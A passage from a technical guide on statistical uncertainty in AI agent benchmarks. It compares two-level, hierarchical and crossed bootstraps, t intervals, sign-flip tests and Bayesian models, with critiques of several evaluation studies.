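### Why run noise counts almost twice

The true variance of an average over n tasks is (σ_T² + σ_W²/k)/n, as before. A good bootstrap should reproduce this variance on average.

Drawing whole tasks falls short by a factor of (n − 1)/n, because it leaves out the small-sample correction:

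Expected variance from drawing tasks = ((n − 1)/n) × (σ_T² + σ_W²/k) / n

The run noise σ_W²/k is already in this expression. Redrawing k runs inside each task then adds the variance of a mean of k draws from k observed results, which falls short by a factor of (k − 1)/k for the same reason:

Expected variance added by redrawing runs = ((k − 1)/k) × σ_W² / (nk)

Let w be the share of run noise in the variance of a task's mean, (σ_W²/k) / (σ_T² + σ_W²/k). Adding the two parts and dividing by the true variance gives

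Two-level variance / true variance = 1 − 1/n + w(1 − 1/k)

With many tasks and many runs, the method counts the between-task variance once and the run noise almost twice. With 100 tasks and 16 runs each, for instance, it counts run noise 1.93 times. Its variance estimate is right on average only when w(1 − 1/k) equals 1/n, because the surplus from the runs then cancels the shortfall from having few tasks.

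Run noise accounts for 0.057 of the 0.196 variance among task differences between A and B, so w is 0.057/0.196, or 0.29. The ratio is 1 − 0.125 + 0.29 × 0.75, or 1.09.

| Method | Standard error | Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Task-clustered bootstrap | 0.147 | −0.04 to 0.54 |
| Paired formula | 0.157 | −0.06 to 0.56 |
| Two-level bootstrap | 0.164 | −0.07 to 0.57 |

The two-level bootstrap comes closer to the paired formula here than the task-clustered one does, but this is a coincidence of having eight tasks. The two errors would have cancelled exactly at a w of 0.17. With 80 tasks and the same w as here, the two-level standard error would be about 10% too large and the task-clustered one less than 1% too small.

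The 0.164 has a simple composition. A bootstrap that keeps the eight tasks fixed and redraws only the runs has a standard error of 0.073, and 0.147² + 0.073² = 0.164². The two-level bootstrap therefore adds the uncertainty about these eight tasks to the uncertainty about tasks in general, although the second already includes the first. (The 0.073 is itself lower than the 0.085 that the formula gave for the fixed tasks, because four runs understate their own variance by a quarter. Wei and colleagues, who redrew only runs, had twelve per task, which reduces the error in the standard error to about 4%.)

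The next table gives the expected ratio of each bootstrap's standard error to the true standard error, for four runs per task. A ratio of 1.00 is correct.

| Tasks | Task-clustered | Two-level, w = 0.1 | Two-level, w = 0.3 | Two-level, w = 0.6 | Two-level, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
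| 200 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

The error in the task-clustered bootstrap depends only on the number of tasks, n, which the evaluator knows, so multiplying the standard error by √(n/(n − 1)) removes it. The error in the two-level bootstrap also depends on w, which the evaluator has to estimate from the same few tasks. Correcting the task-clustered standard error is therefore the better choice, even on small panels, where redrawing runs sometimes helps.

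The surplus rises and then falls as the number of runs per task grows. With one run per task, redrawing changes nothing, so the two bootstraps are the same. With very many runs, there is little run noise left to count twice. For two models like A and B, the surplus peaks at 24% of the true variance with three runs per task and drops to 9% with sixteen. Agent tests commonly use three to five runs per task, which is near the peak.

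### Two simulations that seem to disagree

In July 2026, engineers at the job site Indeed published a simulation of five ways to bootstrap repeated model outputs. An imaginary model sorted inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%. Each of the 2,000 trials drew a new set of inputs and outputs and computed intervals from 5,000 bootstrap samples. Four of the five methods use repeated runs, and these are their results for 200 inputs with five runs each:

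| What goes into each bootstrap sample | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs with all five runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Inputs, then five redrawn runs for each | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Inputs, then one run for each | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Inputs, with the five runs reduced to their most common answer | 0.0% | 0.089 |

The first row is the task-clustered bootstrap and the second is the two-level bootstrap. The two-level bootstrap reaches 98.9% coverage because its interval is 31% wider than it needs to be. The variance formula predicts this almost exactly. The simulation's intraclass correlation is about 0.025, which makes w about 0.89 and the expected ratio of widths 1.31. For two and three runs per task, the formula gives ratios of 1.22 and 1.27, which match the simulation.

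The other two rows measure different quantities. Drawing one run per input gives the spread of a single-run score, which is much noisier than the five-run average that the interval is meant to describe. Taking the most common answer changes the quantity being estimated. If a model with two possible answers is right 70% of the time on every input, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, so an interval around the majority's accuracy becomes increasingly likely to exclude the true 70% as the data grow. The majority version is appropriate for a product that takes a vote among several runs.

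An intraclass correlation of 0.025 is very low, and Indeed acknowledges that it exaggerates the differences between methods. The agents that Mustahsan and colleagues measured had correlations of 0.30 to 0.77. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same 200 inputs and five runs, the two-level interval would be only about 6% too wide and would cover about 96% of the time.

The correlation for a difference between two systems can be high or low. Indeed also compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On the mathematics questions, the correlation for the difference was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B. By the formula, redrawing the five runs would widen Gemma's interval by 1% and Qwen's by 31%. Step-by-step reasoning helped Gemma consistently on particular questions, so its reruns added little noise. Qwen's scores with and without reasoning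 were only a point apart, and most of the variation in its differences came from the runs.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, seem to find the opposite. They built DigiWorld, a test of agents that operate 15 imitation phone apps through the screen. Each app has a set of scenarios, such as sending money to a contact, and each scenario comes in many configurations with different data, colours and starting screens. Their bootstrap keeps the 15 apps fixed and redraws scenarios within each app, then configurations, then runs.

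To test it, they simulated 15 apps with eight scenarios each, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration, with success rates and spreads taken from real DigiWorld results. Resampling only the runs gave 17% coverage. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and also resampling scenarios raised it to 95%. They conclude that every level of resampling is necessary.

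The simulation doesn't support that conclusion, because it added the levels from the bottom up. Apart from a textbook formula, every method it compared resampled the runs, and none resampled scenarios alone. The results show that leaving out scenarios works very badly, but not whether the lower levels are still needed once scenarios are resampled.

For the missing case, the variance formula shows that drawing eight whole scenarios within each app captures seven eighths of the true variance on average, so an interval based on that variance would cover the true value about 93% of the time. The shortfall is one eighth rather than 1/120 because the bootstrap draws each app's scenarios separately. With only 200 simulated experiments, chance moves a coverage figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so 93% and 95% would be hard to tell apart.

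The paper's figures also suggest where the last two points of coverage came from. An interval that covers 56% of the time is about 39% as wide as it should be, so redrawing configurations and runs supplies about 15% of the true variance. Adding the seven eighths from redrawing scenarios gives 103%, which is close enough to produce 95% coverage. Redrawing configurations and runs made up for the variance missing because there were few scenarios, as redrawing runs does for A and B.

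A further simulation in the appendix did leave out lower levels. When difficulty did not vary within an app, the full procedure gave 100% coverage with an average interval width of 0.061. Coverage stayed at 100% when either lower level was dropped, but the average width fell to 0.024 without the configurations and 0.046 without the runs. The full interval was therefore at least two and a half times as wide as necessary. The formula predicts the most double counting in this case, since nearly all the variation is noise from the lower levels.

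The two studies therefore agree. D'Oro and colleagues started by resampling runs and found the interval useless until they also resampled scenarios, while Indeed started by resampling whole inputs and found that resampling runs as well only widened the interval.

D'Oro and colleagues also tried to measure the harm done by bad intervals. For each app, they multiplied the chance of picking the worse of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, by the true gap between them. They then added up this *expected regret* over the apps where an interval identified a winner. Textbook intervals gave a total of 9.8%, and the hierarchical bootstrap reduced it to 6.0% by identifying no winner on three more apps. This is a fair argument against the textbook intervals, but not for redrawing at every level, because the measure doesn't penalize failing to identify a winner, and an interval too wide to ever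 identify one would have zero regret.

### The theory and a correction

Field and Welsh (2007) studied the same problem in *Bootstrapping clustered data*. They asked which bootstraps give a *consistent* variance, one that approaches the right value as the data grow. Drawing whole clusters was consistent under both of the models they studied, including the random-effect model, in which each cluster has its own true level and individual results scatter around it. That is the model behind σ_T² and σ_W². A bootstrap built from residuals, the deviations left after subtracting each cluster's level, was consistent under only one of the two. They also found that the two-stage bootstrap has "excess variation" and that drawing whole clusters understates the variance when clusters are few, both of which follow from the formula above.

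A correction for the double counting has existed since 1997, when the statisticians Davison and Hinkley proposed one in their textbook on the bootstrap. The idea is to pull the task means together before drawing them, by just enough to make room for the noise that the redrawn runs will put back:

1. Replace each task's mean with c × (overall mean) + (1 − c) × (task's mean).
2. Subtract each task's original mean from its runs, and divide these deviations by √(1 − 1/k) to undo their shortfall.
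3. Draw n of the shrunken means with replacement.
4. To each one, add the average of k deviations drawn with replacement from the pool of all deviations.
5. Average the n results, and repeat.

The amount of shrinkage comes from

(1 − c)² = n/(n − 1) − n·s_W² / (k·SS)

where s_W² is the estimated within-task variance and SS is the sum of squared distances of the task means from their average. If the right-hand side is negative, c is set to 1 and every task gets the same mean.

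For A and B, SS is 1.375 and s_W² is 0.229, so (1 − c)² is 0.81 and c is 0.10. Each task difference moves a tenth of the way towards 0.25. Task 5 goes from 1.00 to 0.925, and task 6 from −0.25 to −0.20. With separate pools of deviations for the two models, the standard error is 0.157.

That matches the paired formula's result exactly, as the algebra guarantees whenever the right-hand side is not negative. So for an average of pass shares, the corrected two-level bootstrap takes five steps and several thousand draws to reach a number that one line of arithmetic gives. It can also show the shape of the distribution when results are lopsided, which is why health economists use it for patients' costs. The statistics program Stata has a command for it, *tsb*, which applies the shrinkage by default.

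The correction also fits pass-or-fail data badly. Adding deviations to a shrunken mean produces values other than pass and fail, so they can't be used to calculate a quantity such as the share of tasks solved at least once in four runs. Pooling the deviations adds run noise to tasks that showed none, like tasks 1, 2, 5 and 8. A later variant draws each task's deviations from that task alone. *Cost-Effectiveness of Lifestyle Counselling as Primary Prevention of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* applies this variant to a trial that assigned whole groups of patients to treatments. When every task has the same number of runs, the variant leaves the standard error of a pass rate unchanged.

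Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, tested the corrected method on simulated trials of this kind. They give the same reason for shrinkage, that without it the procedure has "double-counted the within-cluster variance". Each treatment arm had 6, 12 or 24 clusters, and they ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of settings. On average, the corrected bootstrap came closer to 95% coverage than drawing whole clusters did. Neither bootstrap beat a conventional interval with a standard error that allows for clustering. Coverage was 93.5% to 94.8% for the conventional interval and 86.4% to 93.8% for the two bootstraps.

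This is the best evidence for resampling at two levels, since the corrected two-level version improved on resampling whole clusters when there were few clusters. But part of that improvement comes from restoring the factor of n/(n − 1), which doesn't require a second level of resampling. The data were also far more skewed than pass rates can be.

### When each run covers every task

All of this assumes that runs are *nested* in tasks, meaning that each run belongs to one task and is unrelated to runs of other tasks. Separately started agent attempts usually meet this assumption, even if attempts at different tasks share a label such as "run 3".

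Runs are *crossed* with tasks when each run covers the whole panel and something about the run affects every task. This usually happens when the runs come from separate trainings of a model. For example, a developer might train a model three times from different random starting points, or seeds, and test each trained model on the same 100 tasks. A lucky seed then raises the score on many tasks at once. The five successive checkpoints that Wang averaged for each SWE-bench issue have the same layout, because each checkpoint attempted all the issues.

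Crossed data need another variance formula. Let σ_R² be the variance of the runs' overall levels and σ_E² the variance left over for particular combinations of run and task:

Variance of the average = σ_T²/n + σ_R²/k + σ_E²/(nk)

The middle term does not depend on n, the number of tasks. If the overall ability of trained models has a standard deviation of 2 points, an estimate from three of them has a standard error of at least 1.2 points, however large the panel. The task-clustered bootstrap misses this term because it uses the same three runs in every draw. The evaluator therefore has to resample runs here, unless the claim is only about those three trained models.

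The natural method is to draw tasks and runs separately and use the results of the drawn tasks in the drawn runs. If run 2 is drawn twice, it counts twice at every task. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, studied this method for data such as customers' ratings of products, where each customer rates many products and many customers rate each product. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, had already proved that no bootstrap is exact for such data, and warned that different ways of resampling the same table can lead to drastically different and sometimes misleading conclusions. But Owen showed that drawing rows and columns separately gives approximately the right variance on average in large tables, even if many cells are empty and some rows are much noisier than others.

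On small tables the error can be noticeable. Drawing tasks and runs separately counts σ_T² and σ_R² about once each but σ_E² about three times, once through the tasks, once through the runs and once through the combination of the two. In the other direction, each set of draws understates its variance by a fraction 1/n or 1/k. With only two runs, this removes half of the variance between runs.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured both errors. They simulated two equally good training methods for image detectors, with two to twelve trained models per method, all tested on the same 4,000 items. Because the methods were equally good, an interval for the difference should have contained zero 95% of the time. Their bootstrap resampled the trained models within each method, then resampled one set of items for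 all the models.

Coverage was 98% to 100% when the trained models hardly differed and leftover noise dominated, and 96% to 99% when the two sources of variation were about equal. When differences between trained models dominated, coverage fell to 83.5% with two models per method and returned to 94% or 95% only with five to eight. Resampling only items, the crossed version of the task-clustered bootstrap, gave about 53% coverage in that last setting. Adding trained models didn't help, because the interval didn't account for the differences between them.

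The interval fails with two models per method because a bootstrap draw can only combine the four observed scores, assuming item noise is negligible. A draw has a 1 in 16 chance, about 6%, of taking A's lower score twice and B's higher score twice. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the 95% interval runs from the smallest difference between a model from A and a model from B to the largest. It contains zero only if the ranges of the two methods' scores overlap, which happens two times in three when the methods are equally good.

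If it isn't clear which layout applies, an evaluator can check what the runs have in common. Runs are crossed if there is a shared set of trained weights, a memory that carries over from task to task, or a server fault that affected one whole pass through the panel. Comparing the averages of successive complete passes gives a rough check. If the runs are unconnected, the average over n tasks should vary by about √(σ_W²/n), which is 0.115 for A on the full panel. If the averages differ by much more than that, something is affecting whole passes. With only three or four passes, though, this check would detect only a large effect.

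### Shared tasks drawn as if they were separate

Confusing the two layouts can also make an interval too narrow. *GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that arranges an agent's skills in a graph showing which steps depend on which, and compares it with an agent that has the same skills in a plain list. The comparison covers six sets of tasks, with three runs each. The bootstrap resamples the three runs with replacement, then draws a separate sample of tasks within each drawn run. It uses the same runs and tasks for both systems, so the pairing is sound.

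The problem is the separate sets of tasks. All three runs used the same tasks, so a set that happened to suit the new system would have suited it in every run. In the bootstrap, a favourable set in one run can meet an unfavourable set in another, and the luck averages out in a way that it couldn't in the real experiment. In terms of the variances of the paired differences, and for runs with no overall effect of their own, the comparison is

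True variance = (σ_T² + σ_W²/3) / n

Expected bootstrap variance ≈ (σ_T²/3 + 5σ_W²/9) / n

The task part is a third of its proper size. The run part is too large, but that makes up for the loss only if the intraclass correlation of the differences is 0.25 or lower. Above that, the intervals are too narrow. All the models ran at temperature 0, which tends to make repeated runs more alike and raise the correlation.

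Xia and colleagues justify their method by noting that the same tasks recur across runs and that "treating them as independent would understate variance". The reasoning is correct, but it is a reason not to draw the tasks independently for each run.

They report a significant gain on five of the six sets. If all the variance lay between tasks, the correct intervals would be √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as the reported ones. The gain of 3.3 points on the unseen tasks of ALFWorld, a simulated household, would then have an interval of about −1.0 to 7.6 instead of 0.8 to 5.8. The gain of 3.1 points on the unseen tasks of ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, would also be indistinguishable from zero. The other three gains would remain significant. This is the worst case, and the true intervals probably lie between the two widths.

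Resampling runs first has another weakness when there are only three. One draw in nine picks the same run three times, and the variance between three runs is a poor estimate of the variance between runs in general. If the attempts were started separately, the evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging each task's difference over the three runs and resampling whole tasks. If a run might affect all its tasks together, each draw should use the same set of tasks for every run.

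### Families, tasks and attempts

The best-known bootstrap of this kind in AI evaluation has three levels. It comes from the research organisation METR, which estimates each model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks and about eight runs of each model on each task. By March 2026 the collection had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each.

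To get a confidence interval, METR draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. For each resulting sample, it refits the curve that relates success to task length and calculates the horizon from it. The bootstrap is a sensible choice because there is no simple formula for the standard error of a horizon. Starting with families also suits a claim about software tasks in general.

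Resampling tasks within families and runs within tasks overcounts variance, as redrawing runs does in the two-level bootstrap. For a plain average over 80 families of three tasks with eight attempts each, resampling only whole families would count every source of variance almost exactly once. The three-level version counts differences between tasks in the same family about 1.7 times and run noise about 2.5 times. These figures are only a rough guide to METR's intervals, because a horizon isn't an average, families differ in size and the fit gives each task in a large family less weight. They do suggest that the intervals are somewhat too wide. The size of the excess depends on how strongly families differ, and could be measured by rerunning the analysis with only whole families resampled.

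The excess is unlikely to account for most of the intervals' width. METR names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, and its intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. In one of its checks, leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 7, mostly because it removed five long research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well.

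METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. This works for an interval on one model's horizon, but not for comparing two models. Kwa and colleagues note that the errors of different models are highly correlated, because a draw with many easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so they are more confident in the trend over time than in any single horizon. For an interval on the ratio of two models' horizons, every draw should use the same families and tasks for both models.

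## Intervals from very small panels

With 5 to 15 tasks, bootstrap percentile intervals are too short, and there are several reasons.

Resampling tasks multiplies the variance by the factor (n − 1)/n given earlier, which reduces it by a fifth with five tasks and a fifteenth with fifteen. The percentile interval also extends only about 1.96 standard errors each way, as if the averages followed a normal distribution with a known spread. With few tasks, the standard error is a rough estimate, and when it is too small, the interval is short and often misses the true value. Student's t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier, which depends on the *degrees of freedom*, here the number of tasks minus one.

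The next table combines these two effects for task differences that follow a normal distribution.

| Tasks | t multiplier | Width of percentile interval relative to t interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.78 | 89% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 15 | 2.14 | 0.88 | 92% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.94 | 94% |

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work using 15 cases, and it checked its intervals by simulation. The percentile interval covered the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15, exactly as the same calculation predicts. An interval with t multipliers covered it 93% to 95% of the time.

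Coverage is worse when nearly all tasks pass or nearly all fail. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 95% and it runs once on each of ten tasks. It passes all ten about 60% of the time. Every resample is then identical, so the bootstrap interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate. Coverage therefore can't exceed about 40%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that coverage was erratic and routinely below 95% for true rates of 80% or more and fewer than 50 cases. Coverage can also be too low on larger panels when the true rate is extreme. In a simulation in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), with 110 items from 56 problems and a true rate of 3%, the 95% interval covered the true rate only about 80% of the time.

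A bootstrap also can't draw a kind of task that isn't in the panel. If one task in ten in the population is of a kind that favours B, a panel of eight has a 43% chance of containing none. In the example, B did better only on task 6. Without that task, A is never behind on the remaining seven, so no resample can give B the lead. The percentile interval would then start at 0.07 and exclude zero. The t interval for the same seven tasks runs from −0.07 to 0.72.

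### Does redrawing runs repair the interval?

These are three intervals for the difference of 0.25 on the eight shared tasks:

| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-clustered bootstrap, normal approximation | 0.147 | 1.96 | −0.04 to 0.54 |
| Two-level bootstrap, normal approximation | 0.164 | 1.96 | −0.07 to 0.57 |
| t interval, 7 degrees of freedom | 0.157 | 2.36 | −0.12 to 0.62 |

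The two-level interval is closer to the t interval than the task-clustered interval is. By the same calculation as in the first table, its coverage would be roughly 92%, compared with 89% for the task-clustered interval. The improvement is coincidental, because it comes from the second draw counting run noise twice, and that noise is unrelated to the shortage of tasks.

The second draw can only add width where a model's runs on the same task had different results. The eight shared tasks and two models make 16 sets of four runs. In nine of them, the model passed every run or failed every run. These are both models' sets on tasks 1, 2, 5 and 8, and A's set on task 3. All the extra width therefore comes from the other seven sets, which are B's on task 3 and both models' on tasks 4, 6 and 7.

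A task's true pass probability can lie between 0 and 1 even when all four runs give the same result. A model that passes a task 80% of the time passes all four runs 41% of the time. On task 5, A's lead is exactly 1.00 in every bootstrap draw, although a few more runs might well have reduced it.

If each model got the same result every time it ran a given task, the two bootstraps would be identical, and the two-level interval would be just as short as the task-clustered one, even with only eight tasks. The second draw helps least when the models are consistent, because almost all the uncertainty then comes from the choice of tasks.

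### t multipliers and the studentized bootstrap

The simplest fix is to skip resampling and multiply the standard error from the paired formula by the t value for n − 1 degrees of freedom. For A's pass rate of 0.70 on the full panel of ten tasks, this gives an interval of 0.45 to 0.95 instead of the earlier 0.48 to 0.92.

A t interval corrects the variance and the multiplier, but it is still symmetric, so it doesn't adapt to skewed data, and it can extend past 0 or 1. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared it with three kinds of bootstrap on image segmentation scores. With ten images, the t interval nevertheless had significantly better coverage than each of them on every metric.

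The *studentized bootstrap*, or bootstrap-t, estimates the multipliers from the data:

1. Calculate the average difference and its paired standard error, here 0.25 and 0.157.
2. Draw n tasks with replacement, and calculate the average and the standard error of that draw.
3. Subtract 0.25 from the draw's average and divide by the draw's own standard error.
4. Repeat several thousand times and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios.
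5. For the lower end of the interval, subtract the 97.5th percentile times 0.157 from 0.25. For the upper end, subtract the 2.5th percentile times 0.157.

Counting all 16.8 million possible draws for A and B gives percentiles of −3.21 and 1.99, and so an interval from −0.06 to 0.75. Because the data are lopsided, the upper end is much further out than in the other intervals. Draws with many ties have both a low average and a small standard error, which makes their ratios strongly negative.

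This also makes the method unstable. One draw in 256 consists entirely of ties, so its standard error is zero and its ratio is undefined. The count above treats such draws as the most extreme on the low side. The upper end of the interval depends on a few unusual draws like these.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested percentile, studentized and several other bootstraps in simulations of small AI evaluations. For paired pass-or-fail data, none reached 95% coverage even with 100 items, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer items than that. The t interval is the better default for a panel like the one in the example.

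### Flipping signs

Economists have long faced the same problem, because their data often come from only a few states or regions. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) simulated regressions with 5 to 30 groups of 30 observations and tested a true hypothesis, which a test at the 5% level should reject 5% of the time. With few groups, tests that use the normal multiplier and standard errors that allow for clustering can reject it about 10% of the time. With ten groups, t multipliers reduced the excess rejections but did not eliminate them.

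In those simulations, the studentized bootstrap that resamples whole groups rejected about 8% of the time. BCa, a bias-corrected version of the percentile interval, was no better than ordinary clustered standard errors. The wild cluster bootstrap's rejection rate was not distinguishable from 5%, even with five groups, and it was also close to 5% in a test on real wage data with six states.

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every group in every draw. It starts by assuming that the hypothesis under test is true, calculates how far each group deviates from it, and then keeps or reverses the sign of each group's deviations at random. For a comparison of two models, the hypothesis is a true difference of zero, and the deviations are the task differences themselves. The procedure is then the same as the *sign-flip test*:

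1. Calculate the average task difference.
2. Reverse the signs of any subset of the task differences and recalculate the average.
3. Do this for every possible subset. With n tasks there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs.
4. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the observed one.

The wild bootstrap compares t statistics instead of averages. For a plain average, this makes no difference, because flipping signs leaves the sum of squared differences unchanged, so a larger average always means a larger t statistic.

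Reversing the sign of a task difference is the same as swapping the labels A and B on that task. If the two models were equally likely to pass each task, the swapped data would be as likely as the real data. The test is therefore exact for any number of tasks, and the differences don't need to be normally distributed. But it assumes more than a zero average difference. If A is much better on a few tasks and B is slightly better on many, the averages can be equal while the differences are lopsided. In that case the test is only approximate.

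A and B differ on only four tasks, by 0.75, 1.00, −0.25 and 0.50. Flipping the sign of a tie changes nothing, so there are 16 distinct sign patterns. The observed total is 2.00. Four patterns give totals at least as far from zero (2.50, 2.00, −2.00 and −2.50), so p = 4/16 = 0.25.

The p-value must include patterns that tie with the observed average. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) defines the p-value as the share of draws more extreme than the data. Taken strictly, this definition excludes those patterns, which hardly matters with many groups but halves the p-value here, from 0.25 to 0.125, because there are only four untied tasks.

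With n tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs when the same model does better on every task. For five tasks this minimum is 0.0625, so the result can never be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The minimum is 0.031 for six tasks and 0.008 for eight. Ties raise the minimum. With four ties among the eight shared tasks, it is 0.125, so no pattern of wins on the other four could have made the result significant. More runs per task would turn some ties into small differences, but not those on tasks that both models always pass or always fail.

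To get around the small number of patterns, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods* recommends that, with fewer than about 12 groups, each deviation be multiplied by one of six random weights instead of just 1 or −1. The p-value can then take many more values, but the extra detail comes from the weights, and the label-swapping argument is no longer exact.

The test can also produce an interval. The evaluator subtracts a candidate value from every task difference, runs the test, and keeps the value if the test doesn't reject it at the 5% level. For A and B, the values kept run from −0.08 to 0.63. The upper limit is close to that of the t interval, and the lower limit is slightly higher.

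### When the interval and the test disagree

In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) report a comparison in which the bootstrap and the sign-flip test lead to different conclusions. They wrote short instructions that interrupt a coding agent when it is about to repeat a known kind of mistake, such as leaving a server running in a session that will close. To check whether the content mattered, they compared these instructions with generic review text that interrupted the agent at the same moments. The main comparison covered 14 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with two attempts per task under each condition.

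The agent passed 17 of 28 attempts with the real instructions and 10 of 28 with the generic text, a gain of 25.0 percentage points. The task-clustered bootstrap gave an interval from 7.1 to 46.4, which excludes zero. The sign-flip test gave p = 0.061.

The reported numbers are consistent with nine ties and five tasks on which the real instructions did better. The exact p-value would then be 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, the smallest possible with five untied tasks, and the reported 0.061 would differ only because the test used random permutations. The bootstrap interval excludes zero because no resample of ties and wins can have a negative average, and a resample made only of ties is rare. Even four wins and ten ties would be enough for the interval to exclude zero, although the sign-flip p-value would be 0.125.

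The gain over an agent with no instructions was smaller, at 21.4 points, but its p-value was lower, at 0.032. These results are consistent with six small wins and eight ties. With so few untied tasks, the p-value depends more on how many scores changed in the same direction than on the size of the gain.

The sign-flip result deserves more weight here. The bootstrap interval excludes losses only because the data contain none, which is the same problem as dropping task 6 from the example. Agarwal and Jain report both results and call the effect large but not settled, which is fair. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* has a rule for such cases. When every untied pair differs in the same direction, it treats the percentile bootstrap's bound at zero as an artefact and generally quotes another interval instead. It also reports a sign-flip test on whole clusters of items.

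### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and updates it with the results to get the *posterior* distribution. A range that contains 95% of the posterior is a 95% *credible interval*. In a hierarchical model, each task has its own pass probability, drawn from a common distribution that the analysis also estimates. Four passes out of four then count as evidence that a task's pass probability is high, but not as proof that it is 1.

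Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for such models on small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They designed one model for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. It also suits runs that come in groups by task:

1. Assume that every overall pass rate θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and draw a value d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 1. A small d means that tasks differ greatly in difficulty.
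2. Let each task's pass probability follow a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). Its mean is θ and its variance is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1).
3. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors.
4. Give each pair a weight equal to the probability that it would produce the observed numbers of passes. This probability comes from the *beta-binomial* distribution, which describes pass counts when the pass probability itself varies.
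5. Redraw the values of θ in proportion to their weights, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Simulation experiments compared several interval methods. Each experiment used 100 true pass rates and, for each rate, 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. On small datasets, normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true pass rate less often than they should. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. With grouped questions, only the Bayesian model had the right coverage at all four sizes.

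In the main experiments, the true values came from the same priors that the model assumes. A correctly calculated 95% Bayesian interval then has 95% coverage on average by construction, so those experiments mostly confirm that the calculation works.

Bowyer and colleagues also tried true pass rates that did not follow the model's prior. The Bayesian intervals became too wide for independent questions on small datasets, while coverage stayed close to ideal for grouped questions. But when they fixed the true pass rate, they still drew d from the prior that the model assumes. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how the intervals perform when the prior for the spread between tasks is wrong. With ten tasks, the data can't correct that prior much.

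The prior happens to be reasonable for AI agents. In this model the intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), so its prior median is 0.59, with a 10% chance of a value below 0.30. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 in agents. The prior would make the interval too wide for an AI model that behaves almost the same on every task.

A prior on the difference itself can matter even more. As a simplified example, suppose the observed difference of 0.25 is normal with a standard error of 0.157, and the true difference has a normal prior centred on zero. An evaluator who expects models to differ by about 0.1 sets the prior's standard deviation to 0.1 and gets a credible interval from −0.09 to 0.24, with an 80% probability that A is better. One who expects differences of about 0.5 sets it to 0.5 and gets an interval from −0.07 to 0.52, with a probability of 94%. Neither evaluator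 has made a mistake, so anyone who reports such an interval should state the prior and show the result under at least one other.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) also lists the difficulty of choosing priors and the harder computation among the drawbacks of hierarchical models. But these models can represent relationships that resampling ignores, such as correlations between performance on different tasks.

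Bowyer and colleagues offer a separate paired statistical model for comparing two AI models with one result each per question. Arawjo found that the much simpler Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false positives, and ran much faster. It adds one imaginary win for each AI model before applying a normal formula. Neither method applies directly to four runs per task.

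Bowyer and colleagues reject t intervals as too wide to be useful. They point out that the range from 0 to 1 always contains the answer, and when they compared two models on separate questions, the t intervals for the smallest datasets were wider than 1. But a difference between pass rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so an interval slightly wider than 1 still rules out nearly half of that range. The t interval for A and B is 0.74 wide, which fairly reflects how little can be learned from eight tasks.

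### Two newer applications

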